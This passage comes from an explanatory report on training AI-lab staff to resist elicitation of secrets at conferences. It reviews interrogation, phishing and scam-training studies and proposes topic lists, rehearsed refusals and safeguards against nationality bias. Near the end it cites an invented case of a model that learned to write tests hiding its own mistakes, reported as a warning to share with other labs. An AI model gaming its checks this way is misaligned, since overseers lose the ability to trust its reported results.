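The most likely reason is that a source can follow the advice only if she knows what the interviewer knows. An interviewer who only asks questions reveals little about this, while a Scharff interviewer misleads her by making his guesses sound like knowledge. If she believes he already has a fact, she can confirm it and still be following the advice. In U-Today's *Secrets of the 'Master Interrogator'*, Simon Oleszkiewicz, who helped to run the experiment, similarly attributes Scharff's success to letting prisoners believe that their defences were still working.

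The advice may also have told people to do what they were already doing. Without being taught, Scharff's prisoners saw no point in hiding what he already knew. Both explanations fit the results, but the experiment tested neither.

Rantamäki's team called for future studies to train sources more comprehensively, which is reasonable because hearing about a strategy is different from practising it. With about 60 people in each group, the experiment could also have missed a modest benefit.

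An engineer at a party has an easier task than these sources, who had to say something about the plot to seem helpful to the police. She can keep quiet about her employer's training runs, however much the stranger seems to know. The advice in the experiment would even be harmful for her. An OpenAI engineer who followed it might have confirmed the GPT-4 rumours, reasoning that everybody had already read them.

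### Warnings, keys and phishing emails

Other researchers have tested warnings against social engineering, which means manipulating people into giving away access or information. Junger and colleagues (2017), in *Priming and warnings are not effective to prevent social engineering attacks*, asked shoppers in a medium-sized Dutch town for personal details. Some shoppers first answered questions meant to remind them of online dangers, and others got a warning not to disclose personal information.

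Neither measure reduced what people disclosed. Overall, 79.1% of the shoppers gave their email address and 43.5% gave nine digits of their 18-digit bank account number. There were signs that the warning made people disclose more.

A workplace campaign did better. In *The persuasion and security awareness experiment* (Bullée, Montoya and colleagues, 2015), 31 people visited 118 employees in their offices and asked each to hand over their office key. Half the employees, chosen at random, had earlier received information about such tricks and how to counter them. Of these, 37.0% gave up their key, compared with 62.5% of the others.

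Few people expect to be talked into giving away something they should protect. CREST's *Psychological manipulation* describes a survey of Dutch academics in which only 3% said they would give a stranger their office key. People this confident may not pay much attention to a course on resisting elicitation.

The key may have been easier to protect than the shoppers' details because handing over a key is a single, unmistakable act. An employee who has read about the trick can recognise it when someone asks for her key. Elicitation is more like the shopping-street case, because a remark about how often a lab repeats its training text seems routine, just as a question about an email address does.

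Any benefit may also wear off quickly. In *Telephone-based social engineering attacks* (Bullée, Montoya and colleagues, 2016), callers told 48 university researchers that their computers were sending spam and asked them to download a program. Of the 11 who had received a leaflet about scams and a card holder printed with a reminder one week earlier, 1 did as the caller asked. Of the 11 who had received them two weeks earlier, 6 did, about the same proportion as in the comparison group (12 of 26).

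This is weak evidence for such a rapid decline, because two or three people could have changed the result. Bullée and colleagues also moved anyone who couldn't remember the leaflet into the comparison group, so the groups were no longer random. People who remember leaflets may be more careful in general.

The largest of these trials tested phishing training, which is familiar to most office workers. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025), a hospital system in San Diego sent fake phishing emails to 19,789 employees over eight months. Employees who clicked on the link saw one of four kinds of training page or, in the control group, only an error message. Afterwards, the training groups' click rate was on average only 1.7 percentage points lower than the control group's.

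The choice of email mattered far more. Fewer than 2% of employees clicked on a message about their Outlook password, but 30.8% clicked on one about holiday policy. By the end of the study, 56% had clicked at least once. The hospital's compulsory annual course, which dealt largely with such emails, made no visible difference either. People who had finished it in the past month clicked about as often as people who were overdue to repeat it.

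More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24% of them. Those who completed an interactive session, which made them answer questions about a sample email, were 19% less likely to click later than those who left theirs unfinished. Carefulness alone probably doesn't explain the gain. Careful people may be more likely to finish, but Ho and colleagues point out that people who completed a page of plain text did no better afterwards.

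An earlier trial, *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), had a worse result. A company randomly divided 14,733 employees into 12 groups that received different combinations of warnings, training and feedback. According to Ho's team, employees who got the training fell for more phishing emails than those who didn't. *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), a follow-up, found that a warning about the consequences of clicking again worked as well as teaching material. So when training helps, it may be mainly because it reminds people of the threat. The follow-up also found that training can make employees overconfident.

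*How effective are social engineering interventions?* (Bullee and Junger, 2020) combined 19 experiments with 23,146 people in total. Some interventions worked very well and others not at all. Intensive interventions worked better than light ones, and narrowly focused ones worked better than broad ones. This fits the later hospital results, where a broad annual course and a ten-second glance at a web page achieved very little.

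### Practising on a chatbot

Chatbots make it easier to give many people intensive practice, because one program can play the swindler for thousands of them. *Experiencer, Helper, or Observer* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this approach with 144 older adults in China. Everyone first read about the warning signs of online fraud. Some then chatted with an AI scammer, some tried to talk an AI victim out of being cheated, and some read a record of a scam. A control group did nothing more. Afterwards, everyone read new scam conversations and picked out the warning signs.

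People who had talked to the scammer or helped the victim did better than the control group, and the helpers did best. Deng and colleagues describe an earlier field experiment by AARP, an American organisation for older people, that agrees with this. In it, people who advised others not to fall for telephone fraud became less likely to fall for it themselves.

About a month later, 84 of the older adults took a similar test, and the differences between the groups had disappeared. The smallest group had only 17 people, so the test could have missed a small lasting benefit. A more important limitation for conferences is that every conversation in the tests was a scam, so they can't show whether the practice made people suspicious of honest strangers.

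A larger trial found a much smaller effect. Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ImmuniFraug*, randomly assigned 846 Chinese students either to read official material about a scam or to face the same scam from an AI swindler that could speak aloud and pressure them. On a test where the average score was about 35 points, practice raised scores by an estimated 0.86 points (d = 0.15). The reported group averages, 35.06 and 34.73, differ by even less. Since 92% of the students had already had some anti-fraud education, they may have had little left to learn.

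The students who practised still rated their ability to detect deception at 4.34 out of 5, and the simulation's advantage over traditional methods at 4.48. A lab that judged the course by its feedback forms would have considered it very successful.

Neither trial tested what people do when a real stranger approaches them. *Promoting Online Safety by Simulating Unsafe Conversations with LLMs* (2025) presents another practice tool, but its designers had not yet tested whether it helps people recognise a scam. Xiaowei Chen, who also worked on the study of older adults, came closer to testing real behaviour in a doctoral dissertation. Chen gave employees one of two kinds of anti-phishing training, one of which used role-play, and then sent them three fake phishing emails at work. Both trained groups reported more of the emails than the control group. Only the role-play made people significantly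 more willing than the control group to ask for help.

### Knowing, deciding and rehearsing

Training could protect an engineer's secrets in at least three ways. It could teach her the techniques elicitors use, have her decide beforehand what she won't discuss, or let her rehearse what to say when somebody asks.

The evidence is weakest that knowing the techniques helps people resist them. The sources in Rantamäki's experiment knew a suitable defence but did no better, and neither the shoppers' warning nor the hospital's annual course had a visible effect. The main exception is the employees who were asked for their office keys, but they had to recognise only one trick and refuse only one request. The FBI lists 21 techniques, most of which look like ordinary politeness. An engineer at a social event would have to recognise the one being used while thinking about her answer.

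Nobody seems to have tested whether it helps to decide beforehand what not to say, but there are good reasons to expect it would. The decision doesn't depend on what the stranger knows or wants, and the advice in Rantamäki's experiment probably went wrong because it did. The decision is also narrow, and narrow interventions have done better. The engineer at the after-party was careful only about the token count, which she had already classed as secret.

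Her case also shows how such a decision can fail, since she answered vaguely and still gave the man most of the information he wanted. A list of subjects to avoid is therefore more useful than a list of forbidden facts, though no list will cover everything colleagues have recently discovered.

Some evidence supports rehearsal, though it comes from studies of fraud and phishing. Active practice worked better than reading in the study of older adults, but only slightly better in the study of students. The employees in Chen's study reported more fake emails after training, and the hospital staff who worked through an interactive exercise clicked less often. But most of these people were practising how to recognise a trick. Rehearsing a polite refusal could plausibly help too, because an engineer with a sentence ready doesn't have to choose between being rude and inventing an excuse on the spot.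 However, none of the trials had people rehearse a refusal and then counted how often they used it.

### Why spotting the elicitor is a poor aim

Research on lying suggests that people would seldom succeed in recognising elicitors, even though many would expect a course on elicitation to teach them how. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (2006), by the psychologists Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo, combined experiments in which more than 24,000 people judged whether somebody was lying. They were right 54% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. They recognised 47% of the lies and mistook 39% of the true statements for lies.

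In an invented example, a lab's staff have 2,000 conversations with strangers during a conference week, 20 of them with elicitors. If staff judge strangers as well as the people in those experiments judged statements, they will suspect about 9 of the elicitors and 772 of the 1,980 innocent people. The chance that a suspect is an elicitor is then 9.4 ÷ (9.4 + 772.2), or 1.2%, compared with 1% for any stranger they talk to. The table shows what would happen if a course made staff much better at judging strangers.

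| Share of elicitors and of innocent people judged correctly | Elicitors suspected | Innocent people suspected | Chance that a suspect is an elicitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 47% and 61%, as in the experiments | 9 | 772 | 1.2% |
| 80% of both | 16 | 396 | 3.9% |
| 95% of both | 19 | 99 | 16% |

Even if a course made staff 95% accurate at spotting elicitors, which is unlikely, they would wrongly suspect about five people for every elicitor they caught.

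The number of false alarms in the first row is probably too high for a conference. People in a lie-detection experiment know they are looking for lies. At a conference they would suspect far fewer strangers, so they would also miss more elicitors.

Lie detection also isn't quite the right skill, because a competitor's engineer may tell no lies. His friendliness doesn't reveal his intent either. The US government's High-Value Detainee Interrogation Group (HIG) concluded in a review of the science of interrogation that the most effective ways to get accurate information are non-coercive and depend on rapport, so a skilled elicitor and a pleasant colleague will behave in much the same way.

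An engineer who has already decided not to discuss her lab's data mixture doesn't have to judge whether a stranger is a spy. She can give the same friendly answer to a spy and a doctoral student, and the student has no reason to feel accused. This matters most for researchers with Chinese names, who would probably be wrongly suspected more often than others if engineers relied on such judgments. The engineer can still report a conversation that troubles her.

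### The missing experiment

A decisive trial would have to measure both the secrets people reveal and how much legitimate conversation they avoid. None of the trials above measured both, and in most of them an engineer who said nothing to anyone would get a perfect score.

In such a trial, researchers could recruit staff from several labs and have them spend a few days on an invented project, training small models and finding out which methods fail. This would put no real secrets at risk, but would give people time to become proud of the work and annoyed by its failures. The researchers would mark ten findings as secret and thirty as free to share.

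They then divide the staff at random into five groups:

- no training
- a one-line reminder that people may be after secrets
- a lesson on the elicitors' techniques
- help with deciding beforehand which subjects to avoid
- the same help, plus practice in saying a polite refusal aloud

The second group is included because a reminder protected people against phishing as well as teaching material did. Without that group, researchers could credit a lesson with an effect that a one-sentence reminder would have had.

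Some weeks later, everyone goes to a reception with food, wine and plenty of strangers. Some of the strangers are trained elicitors who want the ten secrets, and others are researchers who are genuinely curious about the project. None of them knows which staff have had which training. The staff have agreed to take part and be recorded, but they don't know which of that month's events is the test.

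A questionnaire would be a poor substitute for the reception. When Zhan and colleagues compared their prying chatbots with a form, people gave much shallower answers on the form. A chatbot could help with the rehearsals, but the final test needs people in a noisy room.

Afterwards, independent listeners count the secrets and the permitted findings in each recording. They should weight each secret by how much it would save a rival. The staff's own accounts of what they revealed would be useful only as a separate measure, because people in the Scharff experiments often got this wrong. The honest visitors can say whether they learned anything and would like to talk again. The researchers should also check whether trained staff avoided visitors with Chinese names.

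Suppose, again with invented figures, that untrained staff reveal 4 of the 10 secrets and 18 of the 30 permitted findings. Staff who learned the techniques reveal 2 secrets and 9 permitted findings, and staff who rehearsed a refusal reveal 2 secrets and 17 permitted findings. Both courses halve the number of secrets revealed, but the lesson on techniques also halves the number of permitted findings people share, while the rehearsal reduces it by only one. Counting only secrets would miss this difference.

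The researchers would have to repeat the test with new elicitors after about two months, because the benefits of both the leaflet and the chatbot practice seemed to fade within weeks.

If training has a large effect, the trial would need only a few hundred people. Suppose 60% of untrained staff give away at least one secret and a good course reduces this to 40%. The researchers would then need about 95 people in each group, or 475 across all five, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A smaller trial comparing only rehearsal with no training would need about 190. Assigning whole teams to the same training would stop colleagues in different groups from passing on what they had learned, but it would require more people. If the effect is as small as the 1.7 points at the hospital, the researchers would need about 13,000 people in each group, which is more than the labs could spare.

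## What can training teach AI staff without silencing them?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google began warning their staff this year without waiting for such a trial. Their advice ranged from avoiding strangers at industry events to not drinking alone in hotel bars, according to IANS's summary of the New York Times report. Some companies also discussed not sending single men to conferences abroad.

The reported advice covers people and places to avoid, but leaves engineers to work out for themselves which facts to protect. An engineer could follow all of it and still give away a training method at her own poster, or at lunch with a former colleague who now works for a rival.

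### What the labs do now

OpenAI already limits which employees can see sensitive algorithms and discuss projects in shared office spaces, under a policy called "information tenting", according to McKay's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown*. Constantin reports that by November 2026 OpenAI had walled off parts of its offices with "tented spaces" and turnstiles, and had put private and public meeting rooms in separate areas. The Korea Daily reports that staff at the top labs also have to use privacy screens on public transport and wipe their whiteboards so that cleaners can't read them.

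Tenting, or limiting project details to the people who need them, can also reduce leaks at parties, because an engineer can't reveal a method she has never heard of. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026) reports that anyone with access to OpenAI's code could see the details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their job. OpenAI has since restricted access to sensitive work, and says it keeps much of its most sensitive code separately under strict controls.

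Such restrictions slow research. City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle* points out that the more a company locks down a model, the fewer people can work on improving it. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" while competition is so tense.

The labs are also hiring counterintelligence staff. *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026) gives figures that Reuters compiled from Revelio Labs, which tracks jobs data. Anthropic hired 33 people for these roles in 2026 through mid-November, up from 14 in 2025 and 9 in 2024. OpenAI hired 22, up from 9 in 2025, and Nvidia hired 16. Most of these jobs pay between $200,000 and $500,000 a year.

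The job advertisements suggest that the new staff will mostly investigate. According to Huxiu's *年薪百万，硅谷大厂急招反内鬼专家* (2026), OpenAI wants a senior investigator with a US security clearance and at least eight years' experience, who can piece together evidence from computer logs, access records and interviews. Anthropic is looking for an engineer to track the hacking groups that target AI labs, and its internal risk staff conduct sensitive interviews. Huxiu describes no teaching duties, so the hiring figures are poor evidence of how well the labs prepare staff for social events.

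Very little is public about the courses. Rhein-Zeitung (2026), like The Korea Daily, reports that OpenAI warns its staff about sexual traps, but no lab appears to have published a syllabus. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether staff learn which topics to avoid, whether they rehearse what to say, or whether anyone checks that the course works. The labs may well teach more than the newspapers report, since sexual traps are more newsworthy than a list of topics.

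### Deciding what to protect

A course could start by having each team sort its work into topics they can discuss freely, topics they can't discuss, and topics they need to check first. Engineers would then make the difficult judgments at their desks, where they can ask a colleague, rather than at a bar. The list has to be short enough to remember after a couple of drinks.

Here is a list for an invented team that prepares training data at a frontier lab:

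| Subject | Closed | Open | Check first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training text | The amount, the mixture and how often the team repeats it | Published papers about data, including the company's own | A cleaning method that "everyone knows" but nobody has published |
| Experiments | Unpublished results, especially failures on large models | Results on the team's posters, and how to find common faults | Results in a paper that is waiting for approval |
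| Schedules | Dates and chip numbers for training runs | Launch dates the company has announced | Reasons for a delay that newspapers have reported |
| People | Who built an unpublished method | Authors of published papers, and the engineer's own pay and hours | A stranger's request for an introduction to a colleague |
| Safety | Working instructions for getting round a safeguard | Published warnings and test results | An unpublished danger that other labs should know about |

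Some remarks mix what staff can share with what they can't. The engineer may tell a stranger that she works too many hours, but if she adds that her hours will improve when the run ends in March, she has revealed a schedule. Opinions are harder to judge. If she thinks a method isn't worth trying, she can ask herself whether she would think so if she had read only published papers. If her opinion comes from an experiment at work, it is as confidential as the unpublished results.

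The team's researchers should write the list, because a security officer is unlikely to know which failed experiment would save a rival $5 million. The security officer can still point out where two entries that are harmless separately would reveal something together, as the chip numbers and the model's size did in the invented estimate of how much text a lab used for training. Engineers who can see other teams' projects also need a default rule, which could be that another team's unpublished work is always closed.

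Each closed topic on the list should have an expiry date. Last year's data mixture may no longer be worth protecting, and if topics are never removed, the list will eventually cover everything an engineer might want to talk about.

### Preparing answers before an event

Brian O'Neill (2026), in *You Don't Need to Work for the CIA to Know Better, Jensen*, recalls that his department head required every intelligence analyst to see him before a first trip abroad. O'Neill expected to talk about what he hoped to accomplish, but the department head asked what O'Neill would do if a beautiful stranger in a hotel bar hung on his every word. O'Neill said he was an Army veteran and knew about such traps, which only made the lecture more intense.

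A lab could copy the timing. A private talk just before a trip is hard to ignore, and the benefits of earlier training may have faded by then, as they seemed to in the trials with leaflets and chatbots. But O'Neill's superior wasn't concerned with slips of the tongue, which are the main risk at a poster session, so a manager at a lab could use the same half hour to go over what the engineer plans to say.

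Most of the questions a researcher will hear are easy to predict. People will ask what she is working on, whether the method on her poster works on bigger models, what the next model will be like and whether she enjoys her job. She can prepare a true answer to each. For example, she could answer the first with, "I work on training data, mostly deciding what to throw away. The part I can talk about is on the poster." The visitor learns what she does and what he can usefully ask her.

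The lab could also give her something new to share, because a presenter who can discuss only what is on her poster will soon bore the people she most wants to meet. Before a conference, her manager might clear two or three unpublished findings that have lost most of their value to competitors, such as a method that failed on a model the company has since retired. She would then have something to offer in know-how trading, and the lab would have chosen what to give away.

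### Rehearsing the FBI's replies

The FBI's brochure lists eight ways to deflect an elicitor. They are sensible, but several sound stiff when read aloud, so each engineer should put them into words she would use. The versions below are invented.

| The FBI's suggestion | In a researcher's own words | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Refer to public sources | "The paper explains that better than I would." | The paper may not answer the question |
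| Ignore the question and change the topic | "Have you eaten? I've had nothing but crisps." | It seems rude if he has asked twice |
| Reply with a question | "What happened when you tried it?" | He may confide something and expect a confidence back |
| Ask why he wants to know | "Are you working on something similar?" | The blunt version, "Why do you ask?", can sound like an accusation |
| Give a nondescript answer | "It depends on the data, as always." | A vague answer can still narrow down a number |
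| Say she doesn't know | "No idea, I've never worked on that." | It is a lie if she does know, and a colleague may expose it |
| Say she would have to ask the security office | "I'd have to check before talking about that." | He may offer to wait for the answer |
| Say she can't discuss it | "I don't talk about our training data. Dull of me, I know." | It is a clue if she says it only when he has guessed correctly |

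The engineer at the after-party answered vaguely, "Low end of that", but still gave away two bits of information. A vague answer is safe only if she could have given it whatever the truth was, as with "It depends on the data".

Staff should practise aloud with a colleague who plays a curious stranger. The colleague could try to draw out the same fact three times, perhaps with a compliment, then a wrong claim, then a pair of figures. The wrong claim probably needs the most practice, because staff have to leave a mistake uncorrected and stay pleasant. A chatbot could play the stranger for extra sessions, though it can't reproduce a noisy room very well.

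In about half of these rehearsals, the stranger should be an honest student who asks about open topics, and the staff member should answer him fully. If staff practise only refusals, they may learn to refuse everything. Talking to the student also helps them practise noticing that most of a conversation is fine.

### After saying too much

Everyone who talks to strangers will sometimes say too much, so a course should teach staff in advance what to do when that happens. An engineer who has said too much at a party should stop adding detail and change the subject. Trying to take the remark back will show the listener which part of the conversation mattered.

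That evening she should write down what she said, as exactly as she can, along with the listener's name and employer and what he asked. Then she should tell the designated contact at work. The company may be able to write to the listener before he uses the secret, which could preserve the secret's legal protection. It might also launch a product earlier, or discover that a colleague had the same conversation.

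An engineer will report a slip only if she thinks it is safe, so the people who take these reports should not be the people who investigate staff. Anthropic recruited from US intelligence for its internal risk roles, which Constantin describes as watching the company's own staff. An engineer who has just made a mistake may not want to phone the people in those roles. A lab could promise not to discipline anyone for an accidental slip reported within, say, two days. The promise would have to exclude deliberate leaks, and some staff would doubt it, but without it the lab will mostly hear from people who haven't let anything slip.

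### Two conversations again

The visitor at the invented poster again says that his group's filter stopped helping on big models. This time the researcher says, "I can only talk about the sizes on the poster. How big was yours when it stopped helping?" He tells her. She points to the chart of the kinds of text the filter removes and suggests he look at what his own version removed.

He leaves with an idea to try, but he has learned nothing about her employer's large models. If he is a doctoral student, the conversation was worth having. If he made up the failed experiment, he has to invent more details or change the subject, and she has lost nothing by helping him.

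At the after-party, the man at the bar complains again that his start-up is short of good text. The engineer still feels sorry for him. "That sounds grim," she says. "There are good papers on repeating data. I'd start with those." His false claim about text written by another model still annoys her, but she says only, "People do argue about that," and asks what his company's models are for.

When he asks whether her lab has 20 trillion tokens or 80, she says, "I don't do numbers, even rough ones." He tells her she must be extremely good at her job. "That's kind," she says. "There are a lot of us." He learns none of what she gave away the first time.

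An honest engineer from a struggling start-up would get less help from this conversation than from the original one. The data-cleaning advice might have saved him weeks. Training can't prevent that loss, but her lab could reduce it by approving some general data-cleaning advice for staff to share.

### Rules about topics and rules about people

The FBI advises people to know what they shouldn't share and to "be suspicious of people who seek such information". With the topic list, staff know what not to share, so they don't need to be suspicious of anyone during a conversation.

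People often base suspicion on nationality. After the FBI arrested a Saudi OpenAI engineer in October, some technology executives and investors renewed calls for the industry to focus on hiring American citizens, according to a Washington Post report quoted in Slashdot's *Saudi OpenAI Employee's Arrest Revives Fears US Tech Companies Are Hiring Spies* (2026). OpenAI's staff had tense conversations about what the arrest would mean for immigrant colleagues. In April, Katrina Mulligan, a senior member of OpenAI's national security team, had called foreign employees a "national strategic asset". She said only half of the world's 300 top AI researchers were American.

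It is unfair to treat people as suspects because of where they were born, since they have done nothing to deserve it and can do nothing to clear themselves. Nationality is also a poor filter, even if elicitors are more common in one group. In the invented conference week, a lab's staff have 2,000 conversations, 20 of them with elicitors. Suppose 300 of the 2,000 are with Chinese citizens, 6 of whom are elicitors. A Chinese visitor is then more than twice as likely as anyone else to be an elicitor (2% compared with 0.8%). But staff who avoided all 300 would snub 294 innocent people and still talk to 14 of the 20 elicitors, probably with less care because they felt safe.

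An intelligence service that knew about the rule could also get around it. *China-linked hackers posed as former US officials* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a phishing campaign in which hackers posed as Americans their targets had reason to trust. Dickson Yeo, a Singaporean, collected reports from Americans for Chinese intelligence. A rival company nearby can send a local engineer with a genuine badge.

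Keeping single men at home would also be a rule about people, though it applies to staff. It would bar some researchers from conferences because of their sex and marital status, even though their married colleagues know the same secrets.

A person's conduct is a better reason for concern. Ma quotes Eric O'Neill, a former FBI counterintelligence operative, as saying that an approach may begin at a conference or over drinks and rarely starts with a request for secrets. His warning signs include a relationship that moves unusually fast, persistent questions about sensitive business, requests to meet influential colleagues and encouragement to keep things secret. Most of these signs take weeks to appear, so they are more useful for deciding whether to report a new friend than what to say at a first meeting.

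### British and American advice

The National Protective Security Authority's *Countries and Conferences*, part of the British Trusted Research campaign, comes close to setting a rule about topics. It advises academics to "be clear on the areas of research that you can, and cannot, talk about", to be polite but firm if someone presses them for more, and to report suspicions when they return. It also calls conferences a unique opportunity to share ideas. Academics should check before they travel whether a contract with a funder or industrial partner restricts what they can present.

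The American sheet from the SECURE Center is vaguer about what researchers can discuss. It tells those who travel to be cautious when discussing their research, but doesn't suggest that they decide beforehand which parts are safe. It is stricter about working with others, and tells them not to enter any agreement or collaboration, spoken or written, with any individual or institution. A researcher who took this literally couldn't agree at a conference to write a paper with someone, although new partnerships are among the main benefits of going. The British authority asks only that academics think carefully and take legal advice before signing anything connected with a conference.

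American and British advice differs less than these documents suggest, since the American bulletin *Safeguarding Academia* also advises researchers to be clear about what they should discuss. An AI lab would do better to start from the British wording.

The British guide is weaker where it judges risk by destination. It suggests asking how well a country protects academic freedom, and describes a 2017 Chinese law that lets intelligence agencies compel people and organisations to help them. This helps travellers decide whether to take a laptop, but it matters less for conversation, because a conference in Sydney draws people from all over the world. The Chinese law is a good reason not to tell a visitor from Beijing a lab's secrets, but engineers shouldn't tell visitors from other places either.

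The British authority warns that nationals of countries with weaker legal rights may be more vulnerable when they travel, and says managers have a duty of care where they could face duress. A lab that follows this advice would ask a Chinese or Saudi engineer what help she wants before a trip home. She is more likely to report pressure on her family to a manager who has offered help than to one who suspects her.

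### Silence or a few secrets?

A lab could avoid all these judgments by telling staff never to discuss work with outsiders. The rule is easy to remember and would stop outsiders from combining harmless fragments. It would also protect secrets that nobody had listed yet, such as a discovery made last week.

But staff would break such a rule constantly, because they have to present posters, recruit people and explain to their friends what they do. Once they are used to breaking it for harmless subjects, they may take it less seriously when the subject is a training run. The rule would also deprive the lab of whatever its staff might have learned from others.

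A lab that gives staff a short list of facts to keep secret accepts that some other secrets will leak so that staff can talk more freely. This tradeoff is worthwhile if a few facts hold most of the value. Suppose a team knows 100 unpublished facts. Ten are worth $2 million each to a rival, and the other 90 are worth $20,000 each. Keeping those ten secret protects $20 million of the $21.8 million total, or about 92%. A short list would protect far less if all 100 facts were worth about the same, or if the team couldn't tell which ten were most valuable.

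That is a difficulty, since OpenAI's staff may have misjudged the value of their early reasoning method. The "check first" column helps only if somebody answers quickly. During a conference, an engineer should be able to message a colleague and get a decision the same day, because a three-week wait amounts to a refusal.

A lab may reasonably put more topics off limits for a while, such as in the month before a launch. The aerospace engineers von Hippel studied did something similar before a contract. Managers should announce when the period ends, or the restrictions may continue indefinitely.

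### Published facts and telling refusals

Staff can safely repeat what their employer has published, as long as they add nothing to it. For example, an OpenAI engineer could have told anyone that GPT-4 was a transformer, but not whether the rumour that it had sixteen experts was true.

Discussing even published facts can give away secrets. If a paper describes five ways to clean data and a visitor asks a researcher which one she would choose, her answer may reveal which one her company uses. If he asks whether the paper's figure still holds for the new model, either "yes" or "no" would give him new information. She can say, "That's what we found for the paper," without discussing current work.

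Refusals can be informative too. Suppose a man has heard a rumour that a lab trained its model on 30 trillion tokens, thinks it has a 50% chance of being true, and asks an engineer at the lab about it. If the rumour is true, she declines to comment 90% of the time. If it is false, she usually laughs and says so, and declines only 30% of the time. When she declines, the probability that the rumour is true rises from 50% to 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.3), or 75%.

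If she always declined, he would learn nothing and the probability would stay at 50%. She therefore has to decline to discuss the subject at all, even when a guess is wildly wrong, and use the same tone each time. "I don't talk about our training data" works better if she says it every time, not only when a guess is good. But this means she can't deny a false and damaging rumour about her own team, though her company's press office can do so publicly if it matters enough.

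Refusing to discuss a subject reveals that the lab considers it sensitive. This is harmless for something as obvious as training data, but it could matter for a project that nobody outside the company suspects. If the lab had a secret robotics project, for example, saying "I can't discuss our robots" would reveal that it exists. For those few projects, staff should change the subject before the conversation gets close to them.

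### Keeping safety talk open

An engineer trained to say "I can't discuss that" may also stay silent about a dangerous fault in a model. The course should tell her plainly that her duty to keep secrets doesn't remove her legal right to report certain dangers and violations, and it should name the authorities and lawyers she can contact. She shouldn't need her manager's permission to contact them, or have to tell the security office first.

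The law may not protect staff who talk to outside evaluators, so those conversations need separate rules. The lab could write down which evaluators its safety staff may talk to, which models they may discuss, and what they must leave out. After the dispute over OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers, staff at any lab might reasonably want this in writing. Clear rules would also help the lab if someone actually broke them.

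For warnings that other labs need, the same-day contact should include someone from the safety team. In the invented case of the model that learned to write tests hiding its mistakes, that person might let the engineer say, "Don't reward it for passing its own tests. Ours learned to cheat." The engineer could leave out the size of the model, the other training steps and what her team did instead. Some warnings can't be separated from a valuable method. A senior manager should have to decide those cases and record the reason, because otherwise the easiest decision will always be to say nothing.

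Staff also need to be able to criticise the course. An engineer who thinks a topic is off limits to spare the company embarrassment should be able to ask someone outside her management about it.

### Signs of too much caution

A lab should measure how much legitimate technical conversation its staff have with outsiders, starting before the course to get a baseline. If it counts only leaks and reports of strangers, it will mistake silence for success. It could train teams in random order over several months and compare those that have taken the course with those still waiting.

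Several changes would be worrying:

- Staff give fewer talks, review fewer papers or start fewer projects with people outside the company.
- Honest visitors to the lab's posters say they learned less than visitors did the year before.
- Contacts between safety staff and outside evaluators fall while the number of models to test stays the same.
- More people answer yes to an anonymous question such as, "In the past three months, have you avoided a conversation you believed was allowed?"

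The lab can also learn from staff requests to check a topic. If staff send 60 in three months and the lab approves 57, the list is probably too broad, and many of those topics could move to the open column. If the requests stop, staff may have learned the rules, or they may have given up asking. The anonymous survey can help the lab tell which.

The lab should also look at whom staff report. Suppose a quarter of the people they met at a conference had Chinese names, but 24 of the 40 reports concerned people with such names. If names made no difference and elicitors were equally common in every group, about 10 reports would. Some of the excess could reflect real approaches, so someone should read the reports to see what each person did. Asking three colleagues for the same figure is conduct worth reporting, but if staff report a Chinese student only for seeming very interested in a poster,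 the lab has reason to change the course.

Collecting these figures could itself frighten people, particularly a count of who talks to evaluators. Someone outside the security team should keep them, and managers should see only totals for large groups.
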